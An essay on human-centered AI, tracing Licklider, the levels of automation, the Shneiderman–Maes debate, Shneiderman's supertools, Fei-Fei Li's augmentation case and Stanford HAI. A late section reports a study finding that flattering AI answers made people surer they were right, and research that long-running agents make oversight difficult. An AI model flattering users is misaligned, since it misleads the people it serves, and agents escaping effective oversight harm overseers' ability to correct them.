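# Human-Centered AI: Ben Shneiderman's Supertools and Fei-Fei Li's Case for Augmentation

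## Tools, agents and the origins of human-centered AI

Human-centered AI is the view that designers should build artificial intelligence to extend people's abilities and serve their goals, while people stay responsible for the results. Two computer scientists did much to make the idea known. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, is a founder of human-computer interaction and argues for what he calls supertools, which are highly automated systems that a person still operates as a tool. Fei-Fei Li, of Stanford University, led the creation of ImageNet, the image collection that helped start the deep learning boom. She argues for research and public policy aimed at augmentation, which means using AI to make people better at a task instead of doing the task in their place. In 2019 she co-founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI).

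### Matching people or augmenting them

The phrase "human-centered AI" reflects a disagreement nearly as old as AI research, over whether to build machines that match human intelligence or machines that make people more capable. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a middle course in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). In older machinery, he wrote, the operator supplied all the initiative and the machine merely extended the operator's arm or eye. Artificial intelligence, at the other extreme, would need no operator. In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work between decisions.

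Licklider's evidence was a log he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, though he admitted that this was a sample of one. He once spent several hours calculating to put six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed a few seconds to see what they showed. He also noticed that engineers of the large automated systems of his day had set out to automate everything, had fallen short, and had left the operators with whatever was too hard to automate. Those operators were "there more to help than to be helped," a problem that later critics of automation would rediscover.

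Licklider did not object to AI as a goal. He thought machines might well surpass the human brain in most functions eventually, and expected only a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would do the best work together. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years to benefit from the partnership, though Licklider allowed that the figure could be 10 or 500. Shneiderman treats augmentation as a principle, rather than as the stage Licklider considered it. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he rejects the idea that autonomous machines can exceed or replace human intelligence, creativity and responsibility in any meaningful sense.

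Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, named augmentation and set out the first full program for it in a report for the Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), the version he published a year later, defined the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it to suit their needs, and solve it. A computer that solved the problem on its own would not meet that definition.

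In this section, a tool is a system that its user operates, choosing what it does and when. An agent is a system that is given a goal, then chooses and takes the steps towards it itself. Automation is how much of a task the machine does by itself. Human control is how far a person can understand, direct, correct and stop what the machine does. The last two definitions leave open whether more automation must mean less human control, though a scale from the 1970s made it look as though it must.

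### The levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, were working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Divers were reaching depths where the work was too dangerous, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do it unaided. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) focuses on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches over a machine that carries out the detailed steps. With one system from Sheridan's laboratory, an operator could guide a mechanical arm through the motions of taking a nut off a bolt, save the sequence, and run it again by pressing a button. The operator could take back control of the arm by pulling on the control stick.

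To sort out the possible arrangements between person and computer, Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels. In the form that later became standard they run roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
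6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. The computer decides and acts with no reference to the person at all.

Further down the list, the computer no longer needs the person's approval, then no longer allows a veto, and finally may not report what it did. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it suggests that more automation always means less human control. He concedes that he had repeated the idea in his own writing. The criticism fits the second half of the list better than the first. A person at level 4 has more help than at level 1 and still makes the decision, although a computer that shows only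 one option hides the others.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. That same year he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined them by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system could then rank high at one stage and low at another. Shneiderman thought the refined version still implied that full automation was the goal. But some researchers used such scales without aiming for full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study in *Ergonomics*, treats the levels as degrees of human and computer control, which is the assumption Shneiderman objects to. It focuses on the middle levels, though, as a way to keep operators involved so that they do not lose track of what the system is doing.

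The best-known descendant of the scale is the one for self-driving cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued it in January 2014, according to its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In the current revision (SAE International, 2026), Level 0 means no driving automation. The system supports steering or speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2, and at either level the driver must supervise continually. At Level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a human must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 no human has to take over within the defined conditions, and at Level 5 the car can drive itself in all conditions in which humans can drive. The everyday example of Level 4 is Waymo's driverless taxis, which Božović (2026) classes at that level in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

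The human's role shrinks as the level rises, so Shneiderman sees the scale as another case of the same trade-off. The standard supports him in one respect, because SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking and stability control out of the scale on the grounds that they act only briefly and do not change the driver's role. A car could therefore have a good deal of automation that helps the driver and still be at Level 0. In SAE's defense, the document is a set of definitions and states that it is not a safety standard, so readers who treat Level 5 as the goal are making that choice themselves.

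### The 1997 debate

Shneiderman argued for user control long before driverless cars, and his best-known opponent was Pattie Maes. She directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory and had founded Firefly, one of the first companies to sell agent technology. They debated publicly in January 1997 at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and again in March at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. In a press release, ACM (1997), the computing society behind CHI, summarized Shneiderman's argument that agents work autonomously but most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Excerpts from the debates appeared later that year as Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

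Shneiderman was defending direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interactions such as dragging a file into an on-screen trash can. In a 1997 paper, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he gave it three principles. The objects and actions of interest stay visible, users point or press labeled buttons instead of typing commands with complicated syntax, and each operation is quick, small and reversible, with an immediately visible effect. People who can see their options and undo their mistakes will explore, and they learn to predict what the next action will do. In Shneiderman's view, people will take responsibility for a result only if they could predict it.

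His main example was FilmFinder, a program he had built with Christopher Ahlberg that let users filter films themselves rather than guessing what they might like. It showed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year of release along the bottom and popularity up the side, and colored by type of film. Users could remove films that ran too long with a slider, show only dramas or only action films with a button, and zoom in on the recent and popular ones. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared, and clicking one brought up a description and the names of the actors. The display updated within a tenth of a second, so users saw the choice narrow as they moved the slider and could widen it again by moving it back.

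Shneiderman drew a better argument from a commercial version of the same program, applied to 4,700 cases of young offenders in Maryland. The display plotted each offender's age against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan, which the agency's rules limited to 25. Some odd lines in the plot looked like a bug, but clicking on them showed young people from a single county, all brought in on the same day on the same narcotics charge after police drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. His doubt was reasonable in 1997, but it applies more to the software of the time than to agents in general.

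His more lasting complaint was about software that adapts itself to its user. If a menu rearranges itself, Shneiderman argued, users have to stop and work out what happened, and they may be unable to predict the next change or restore what they had. His evidence was thin. He pointed to pilots who switch off automatic systems and to people who never trust themselves to program a video recorder. He also reported that users found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar program for house-hunting than with queries in ordinary language, but that is weak evidence about an agent that watches and makes suggestions. A questioner at the January debate complained that the visualizations, though lovely, missed the point because everyone wanted good displays, and asked for examples of agents doing harm.

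Maes had a different kind of user in mind. The existing style of interface dated from a time when each computer had one trained user and every file sat where that person had put it. The World Wide Web changed constantly and had no structure that anyone could draw on a screen. Most of its users would be ordinary consumers, who could not program a video recorder. People also had more and more to keep track of. Maes said that busy people delegate even work they could do well themselves, and that they would need to delegate to software too.

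She used "software agent" to mean a program that is personalized to its user, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change. One of her examples, Letizia, mostly gave advice. It read ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out pages that matched what its user had been reading. Kasbah, an agent in the full sense, traded on its user's behalf. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, go no lower than $9, and keep the price high until nearly the end of two months.

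Maes's central argument was an analogy with car repair. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, "I still wouldn't fix it," because she wanted someone else to do it. She accepted that she would never learn about cars, which was tolerable as long as there was always a mechanic to call, and that she would give up control over the details of the repair while keeping control over what to repair. The analogy is weak because a garage has a reputation and legal liability if the brakes fail, and the agents of 1997 had nothing comparable. On responsibility, Maes replied that people should answer for the agents they use, and that she saw no problem peculiar to agents.

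During the March debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was itself a kind of agent. A colleague was photographing the event with it, and almost all the pictures came out blurred because he did not know that the camera focused only on a small area in the center. Shneiderman, who kept returning to the question of blame, divided it among the photographer, himself for poor instructions, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

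The seriousness of an error turned out to matter more than either speaker's opening position. When asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she worked on problems where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman cited Sheridan's work on supervisory control and said that operators tend to switch off an automatic system they cannot predict, perhaps just when it would have helped. He added that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed.

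By the end, both had made concessions. Maes said agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it. She said an agent needs a good interface around it, and that users must be able to understand and bypass the agent and must never feel out of control. She imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent learned the user's tastes and highlighted part of the display. Shneiderman conceded what he called "half a point," that software may adapt freely beneath an interface that stays predictable. For example, a driver presses the pedal and the car goes, while algorithms under the hood adjust the engine to temperature and fuel mixture. He praised the method behind Firefly, which recommended films and music by comparing users' tastes, on the same grounds. When a questioner asked how much autonomy he would allow, he said he favored more automation as long as it preserved users' "sense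 of control and their responsibility." This position anticipates the two-dimensional framework he published in 2020.

Shneiderman and Maes both often spoke of users *feeling* in control, but a well-made interface can produce that feeling even when the user cannot stop or correct the system. Their debate did not resolve this difference between feeling in control and having control. Shneiderman's later account makes the two sides look further apart than they were. In his *Issues in Science and Technology* essay, he recalls Maes as promoting "machine autonomy," but in the published excerpts she said she preferred to avoid the term "autonomous agents."

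### The spread of the name

The label "human-centered AI" came into wide use between about 2018 and 2020, and people applied it to rather different projects. Li made her public case in a 2018 newspaper op-ed. In 2019 Wei Xu, a human factors researcher, proposed a framework that combined ethical design, technology modeled on human intelligence, and attention to what users need and can use. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, used the term for AI systems that can understand people and help people understand the systems. Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group focused on products and published a guidebook in 2019 for teams designing them. Shneiderman cited Li's article as a sign that leading AI researchers were moving toward his view. He adopted the name in his draft of February 2020, but used it more specifically to call for designers to aim for high automation and high human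 control in the same system.

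## Shneiderman's case for more automation and more human control

Shneiderman's February 2020 draft replaced a single scale with a chart that has two axes, one for automation and one for human control. One of his examples of a system that ranks high on both is a phone camera. Its software sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands. The user sees the picture before taking it, can touch the screen to move the focus, and can crop or brighten the photo afterwards.

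### The four quadrants and the two danger zones

Shneiderman recommends the top right of the chart, with high automation and high control, for complex tasks that nobody yet understands well. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers belong at the bottom right, with high automation and low control, because they have to act before a person could step in. He therefore asks for extensive testing beforehand and monitoring in use. The top left, with high control and low automation, is for activities like baking or playing the piano, which people want the satisfaction of doing themselves. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines sit at the bottom left, with little of either.

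He also marks two regions as dangerous. One is excessive automation, and his example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model whose two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Angelique Taylor describes in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (2022) how an anti-stall system acting on a faulty sensor kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. According to Shneiderman, the designers relied on a single sensor and were so sure the system could not fail that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

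The other danger is excessive human control, which lets people make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman's remedy is the interlock, a device that blocks unsafe actions. A jet's reverse thrusters, for instance, engage only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600°F.

Interlocks complicate the call for more human control, since each one takes a choice away from the user. By the end of the paper, Shneiderman asks for "appropriate control," which requires somebody to decide what is appropriate. He admits that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation, and his discussion of elevators shows why. He says standard conditions let the computer take over more of the task in elevators. A few pages later, he presents them as a model of high control because passengers choose a floor and can watch the elevator's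 progress.

### One pain pump, four designs

The paper's most detailed example is a pump for patients who are recovering from surgery or have severe cancer. Shneiderman sketches a version for each quadrant:

- **Low automation, low control.** A drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine at a regular rate.
- **High automation, low control.** The machine chooses the doses and varies them by time of day, activity and readings from body sensors. None of the sensors can measure how much pain the patient feels.
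- **Low automation, high control.** The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. An interlock guards against overdose by locking the trigger, typically for 6 to 10 minutes after a dose, and by capping the total over a period of 1 to 4 hours.
- **High automation, high control.** The patient still squeezes a trigger, but sensors and machine learning set the dose to suit the patient and the disease, and prevent an overdose. Patients can find out how the pump works and why it limits them. Staff in a hospital control center monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and review the records.

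The fourth design is probably the best pump, but it does not simply give patients more control. Patients using the plain trigger determine how much medication they get, within the limits, whereas patients using the automated pump ask for relief and the software picks the amount. The automated pump gives patients an explanation and hospital staff a way to supervise. Whether human control has increased therefore depends on whose control is counted, and over what, which cannot be shown on a single axis.

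### From agents to supertools

A second paper from 2020, *Design Lessons from AI's Two Grand Goals*, describes two goals that AI research has pursued, emulating human behavior and building useful applications. In his summary, Shneiderman calls both valuable but says designers go wrong when they apply the lessons of the first to the second. They then build a machine that resembles a person for users who wanted something they could understand, predict and control.

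He works through four choices of this kind and looks for a compromise in each. He would build a powerful tool rather than an intelligent agent, though AI methods can run inside the tool, as they do in the phone camera. This extends the partial concession he made to Maes in 1997. He prefers a teleoperated device, which a person steers from a distance, to a simulated teammate. Automation can still refine the operator's movements, as in surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise incisions. He also prefers supervisory control to an autonomous system. NASA's Mars rovers, for example, make some movements on their own, but a room full of operators manages the mission as a whole. Finally, he favors appliances such as ovens and thermostats over humanoid robots, but he grants that humanlike machines can entertain people and might keep older people company.

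Shneiderman bases these preferences on the belief that people and computers are different in kind. Computers have fast algorithms, advanced sensors and powerful motors, and a designer who copies a human being may waste those advantages. Only people bear responsibility, so a design should make clear who decided what. Shneiderman also sees people as the creative force and computers as support for them.

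By 2021 Shneiderman was calling the kind of system he wanted a supertool. He used the word to counter the idea that tools are weak, since a supertool may do things no person could. Taylor, who designs hospital robots, disagrees that supertools should replace robots. She argues that some jobs need a machine with a body, and points to the da Vinci surgical system, which can work through smaller incisions than a surgeon using traditional techniques. But a surgeon operates the da Vinci, so it is already close to Shneiderman's teleoperated device. Their real disagreement is over whether a computer can ever count as a teammate, which Shneiderman denies.

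Some researchers outside Shneiderman's field share his complaint about the direction of AI research. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much research goes into trying to automate all human labor and too little into augmentation. They blame economic incentives and the culture of computer science. Unlike Shneiderman, they do not base their argument on what machines are, and they accept that automation is sometimes clearly good.

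### Governance and the 2022 book

Good interfaces cannot make a system safe if the company behind it is careless. Shneiderman's third paper of the period makes 15 recommendations for governance, five each for software teams, organizations, and the industry. Software teams, for example, should build in audit trails, like the flight recorders on planes. Organizations should report failures and near misses openly. At the industry level, insurers could refuse to cover AI systems that fall short of set requirements, much as they have long pushed builders to follow building codes. Shneiderman acknowledges skeptics who think competitive pressure will make such commitments modest and short-lived.

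The book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) expanded the three papers and gave the skeptics a chapter at the end of each part. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, received it warmly. HFES's *Book Review* (2022), from the field's professional society in the United States, welcomed Shneiderman as a "kindred spirit" in computer science. The reviewer found the book repetitive, wanted more of the field's recent research, and noted that some later passages, such as those on accident investigation, had little to do with AI in particular. Taylor pointed out that the approach takes time and staff that many organizations lack. Ron Baecker, a fellow pioneer of human-computer interaction, praised the book but raised a harder problem, which is that people may have too little time to exercise control in self-driving cars, care for older people and autonomous weapons.

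### Mammograms

Shneiderman named reading mammograms and driving cars as tasks that AI researchers try to automate fully. Large-scale evidence on both has since appeared. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

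Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and the false alarm rate was nearly the same in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group. That difference could easily have been due to chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. An earlier analysis of the same trial, described in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

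The trial is good evidence that AI can improve a screening program that keeps its radiologists, but weaker evidence for keeping them, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist still had to do the reading. But the researchers had built that requirement into the trial, so it was not a finding. The system also replaced some of the radiologists' work, since much of the saving in workload came from sending one radiologist cases that two would otherwise have read.

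In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI generally did better than people working alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combining the two tended to improve results when the person alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone did better.

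Those experiments used systems that are now several years old, so the averages are weak evidence about any current model. The pattern is still a problem for Shneiderman, because it implies that human control reduces accuracy when the machine is better at the task and the person cannot tell when to overrule it. The Swedish trial does not contradict this, because it compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and people with AI usually do better than people alone.

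### Driverless cars

Waymo's taxis are a harder test of the framework. In 2020 Shneiderman judged that self-driving cars had high automation but inadequate human control, and he set a goal of cars with plenty of both by 2040. He thought it might be too optimistic to expect passengers to be able to read or sleep on the way within the next decade. Six years later, Waymo provides more than half a million driverless rides a week, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

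Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent (roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025). For crashes causing serious injury or death, it calculates a reduction of 95 percent, or 55 crashes. Waymo's cars were in only about three crashes that serious, so a few more would change the percentage noticeably.

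There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of those miles. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Even so, the 82 percent reduction could be considerably overstated and Waymo would still have an advantage.

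On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101. In another incident, a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions, but Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The crash figures don't show whether the regulators overreacted. An earlier edition of Waymo's analysis used human crash rates on surface streets as the benchmark, which makes it of little use for judging safety on freeways.

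Shneiderman deserves some credit for including construction zones and police instructions in his 2020 paper's list of special cases that would call for a human-centered approach to driving. He also expected regional centers to supervise thousands of cars, somewhat as air traffic controllers do. Waymo has remote staff who can help when a car has trouble, which is why Reimer objects to the phrase "autonomous driving".

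But these staff do not drive the cars, and a passenger chooses little beyond the destination. If that is low control, then a system with low human control has prevented many injuries. If Shneiderman replies that supervision and choosing a destination amount to high control, as choosing a floor in an elevator seems to, then his chart can fit almost any outcome. The more natural reading is that driving on mapped city streets has been moving towards the bottom right of the chart, where he puts tasks that have become predictable, and that driving on freeways with unexpected closures has not got there yet.

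Giving the driver more to do would not necessarily have been safer. Shneiderman concedes in his paper that people struggle to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act, and that automation erodes the skills they need when it fails. He criticized Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, partly because its name encouraged drivers to relax. A driver who must watch a car that rarely makes a mistake is nominally in control but may be unable to intervene in time.

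### The claim about creativity

A recent result in mathematics tests the view that people are the creative force. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solves a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The paper's algorithm finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified what OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had produced.

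This is hard to reconcile with what Shneiderman wrote about human creativity in his *Issues in Science and Technology* essay. He could reply that the model had no intention of solving anything, or that creativity requires a person who cares about the answer. Either reply would save his claim by redefining creativity, and the claim would then give designers little reason to expect better ideas from the human partner. The episode fits his point about responsibility better, because three people checked the proof, put their names to it, and would have to answer for a mistake.

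### Control panels for chatbots

Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, recall that early advocates of human-centered AI were clear about what needed doing, but became less so once generative AI could take on all kinds of knowledge work. Shneiderman responded in a conference keynote on March 23, 2026, by again advocating direct manipulation. He described the talk a week later in a post to his Google Group, *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026).

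Shneiderman proposed that users begin with a request in ordinary language and then refine it on a control panel with buttons, menus and sliders. The AI would set the defaults and make recommendations. He argues that people recognize an option more easily than they recall it. ChatGPT, he said, has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about and so never ask for. His redesign displays a selection of goals, tones and formats, and removes any suggestion of a humanlike agent. He believes users would take on more ambitious work as a result, but he offers no test of this. The design could plausibly help users choose the form of an answer, but it does less to help them judge whether the answer is true.

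Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, had exchanged messages with Shneiderman before the conference. Shneiderman wrote that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)" and that calling it an agent causes many of the misconceptions Shah had described. Shah agreed that AI has no agency of its own, but he thought "just a tool" understated what was at stake. In his view, AI systems, unlike a hammer, alter what their users believe they know, sap their motivation to learn, and blur who deserves credit and who is accountable. He attributed these effects to companies deploying AI systems as if they were agents. He added that "supertool" captured the point well and that he wished he had used it.

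Shah's objection stands despite the compliment, because Shneiderman's design theory relies on a user who knows what they want and accepts responsibility for the result, and the technology Shah describes can weaken both. Shneiderman himself cites some evidence for Shah's side in his post, a study in *Science* in which Myra Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers from AI left people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologize or repair a relationship. Shah suggested settling the design question with a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box.

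Agents that work for hours without supervision pose a further difficulty. After the keynote, Ryen White, a researcher who has argued that agents will transform search, wrote to Shneiderman that control seemed especially interesting now that AI can handle "long-running, complex tasks." A panel for setting tone and format offers little control over such tasks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make effective oversight difficult and that prolonged use erodes the skills an overseer needs. These are the problems of vigilance and de-skilling that Shneiderman left open in 2020. Mitchell and her co-authors want developers to treat the overseer's needs as equal in importance to the agent's capability, with interfaces that support critical judgment and working practices that maintain people's skills.

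## Fei-Fei Li's case for augmentation and the work of Stanford HAI

Shneiderman writes mainly for people who design software, while Li makes her case to a wider group, including the researchers who decide what AI should be able to do and the governments that pay for much of their work. She set it out in a 2018 *New York Times* op-ed, which Google republished as *How to make AI that's good for people*. She was then chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud.

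### Three goals

Li's first goal is AI that reflects more of the depth of human intelligence. A program from her lab had captioned a photo as a man riding a horse but missed that both were bronze. Li thought machines that perceive so little could hardly anticipate what people need. She expected cognitive science, psychology and sociology to provide part of the remedy, and pointed out that AI had borrowed from such fields before. Deep learning drew on research on the visual cortex of cats, and ImageNet was based on a psychologist's project to organize the concepts of English. The captioning error is weak evidence about current models, but her point about other disciplines doesn't depend on it.

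Her second goal is for AI to enhance people, not replace them. In an operating room, software and specialized hardware could keep track of mundane tasks and guard against error, fatigue and distraction, while surgeons concentrate on what they do best. In elder care, sensors could monitor drug dosages and go through safety checklists, leaving carers more time for the people they look after. Li doubted that robots would ever be ideal carers.

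The third goal is for concern about AI's effect on people to guide its development at every step. Li accepted that no amount of ingenuity would remove the threat to jobs. She also raised concerns about bias, the conflict between AI's need for data and people's privacy, and international rivalry.

The second goal depends on a division of labor that may not last. Li expected machines to take over the repetitive, error-prone and dangerous parts of a job and leave people the creative, intellectual and emotional parts, for which they were "still best suited." But the spanning-tree algorithm, which came mostly from GPT-6.2 Astra, was intellectual work. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values* (2024), *Issues* asked Li what might always lie beyond AI, and she named only compassion and love.

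Li's memoir, *The Worlds I See* (2023), helps explain why so many of her examples involve health care. She tells the story of ImageNet alongside her family's move from China and her mother's long illness, and describes how time in hospitals led her to study sensors that could help medical staff. In the *Issues* interview she said there are too few people to do this work. Augmentation is easiest to defend when staff are scarce, since a sensor that detects a patient falling at night may do a job that nobody was doing before.

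### Where Li and Shneiderman part

Li's first goal belongs to the tradition of emulating people, which Shneiderman regards as a poor guide for designing useful products. She also called machines "partners" in securing human well-being, but he denies that a computer can be a partner or teammate.

Li's account of what she wants narrows the gap. In New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics*, Anne-Marie Slaughter asked her whether augmenting people meant learning how they function so that machines could mimic them. "Almost," Li replied, but she didn't think it was "necessarily mimicking." She wants machines to understand people without having to resemble them, and to do what machines do best, such as remembering and combining more data than a person can. A rescue robot, for example, would still need to work out where an injured person hurts and how that person can move.

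Shneiderman's priority is for people to understand the machine. A system can also be designed to understand its user, but the two aims can conflict, because software that adjusts to its user's condition is harder to predict. Shneiderman made this complaint about adaptive menus in 1997. Li's elder-care sensors also give the carer more information, but the person in the bed may have no say over what the sensors record. Her op-ed mentions privacy as a general concern but does not apply it to this example.

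Shneiderman and Li both hold that responsibility stays with people. Li says that AI is a tool and that tools have no values of their own, only human ones, an idea she credits to the technology ethicist Shannon Vallor. Under this view, a company cannot blame its software, but it remains unclear whose values a system will reflect when its makers, its users and the people it affects want different things. In the *Issues* interview, Li described rings of responsibility that widen from the individual to the community and then to society, but she gave no rule for when they conflict.

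### The institute and its ethics review

Stanford HAI opened in the spring of 2019, after about two years of preparation. Li founded it with John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost, and the computer scientists Chris Manning and James Landay, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). The institute's three founding principles restate the op-ed's goals, but put the study of AI's effects on society first. Li told New America that this study deserved as much effort and money as improving the technology. By 2026 the institute had a network of more than 400 scholars and had awarded $60 million in grants.

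Critics of the launch pointed out that of the 121 faculty members on the institute's first list, more than 100 appeared to be white and none appeared to be Black. This was awkward for Li because around 2014, when prominent people were warning about Terminators, she had thought the real crisis was the lack of diversity among AI researchers. She was then the only woman on the faculty of Stanford's AI lab. In 2015 she and her former student Olga Russakovsky started a summer camp there for two dozen high school girls, which grew into the nonprofit AI4ALL. Judging by the institute's list, recruiting future researchers had not yet done much to diversify the senior faculty.

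The institute's most concrete attempt to act on its principles is the Ethics and Society Review. University ethics boards mostly consider harm to the people who take part in a study, so a project can pass their review yet produce a technology that harms others. Applicants for Stanford HAI grants write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines comments on the statement and can ask for changes. Researchers receive the money only after completing the review.

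In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, published an evaluation of its first year. The panel had considered 41 proposals, and its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers are encouraging, since academics might have resented the process, but they are self-reports to a program that controlled the researchers' funding, and they don't show whether any project did less harm as a result.

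### The Turing Trap

Li told *Issues* that higher productivity "doesn't automatically translate into shared prosperity." Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist and senior fellow at the institute, had supplied a detailed argument for that worry. The title of *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine's intelligence by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson accepts that machines that imitate people can create great wealth. His concern is what happens to everyone else's power to claim a share of it:

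1. A machine that lets people do something new makes them more valuable. Employers still need them, so they can insist on a share of the proceeds.
2. A machine that imitates what workers already do gives employers a substitute for them. Their wages and their say in decisions both suffer.
3. Much of workers' power comes from knowledge in their heads, which nobody can take away or own. Once that knowledge is in digital form, a company can own it, copy it and concentrate it.
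4. A government could redistribute the gains, but people whom the economy no longer needs would have little leverage if those in control later changed the terms.
5. Concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power. People without either then have no way to improve their position, and this is the trap.

The fourth step is the most important, because redistribution is the obvious answer to the first three. Brynjolfsson supports the fourth step with the history of free trade. Economists promised that the winners would compensate the losers, but in his account the winners gained power and went back on the deal.

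He thinks three groups lean towards imitation. Researchers like copying a human ability because they already know the task is possible and useful, which makes it a safe project for a graduate student. Managers find it simpler to replace one task at a time than to reorganize a business, and labor is usually their largest cost. Policymakers have taxed work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate in the United States was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

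Brynjolfsson also argues that imitating humans is less ambitious than augmenting them. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but they would still have treated illness with bloodletting instead of modern medicine. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services.

He proposes changing these incentives. He would stop taxing wages more heavily than capital and might even favor wages, for example with a larger tax credit for low earners. He wants governments to fund training, because a company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor. He would also replace the Turing test with benchmarks for what people and AI systems can achieve together that people could not achieve alone. He doesn't want to slow the technology down. In a note, he says he prefers taxes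 and training to rules about particular technologies, because it can be hard in practice to tell which ones replace workers.

That admission leaves him open to criticism. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's skill can augment many other people. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill and taxi drivers' wages fell, while millions of people who knew how to drive but not how to navigate could now do similar work.

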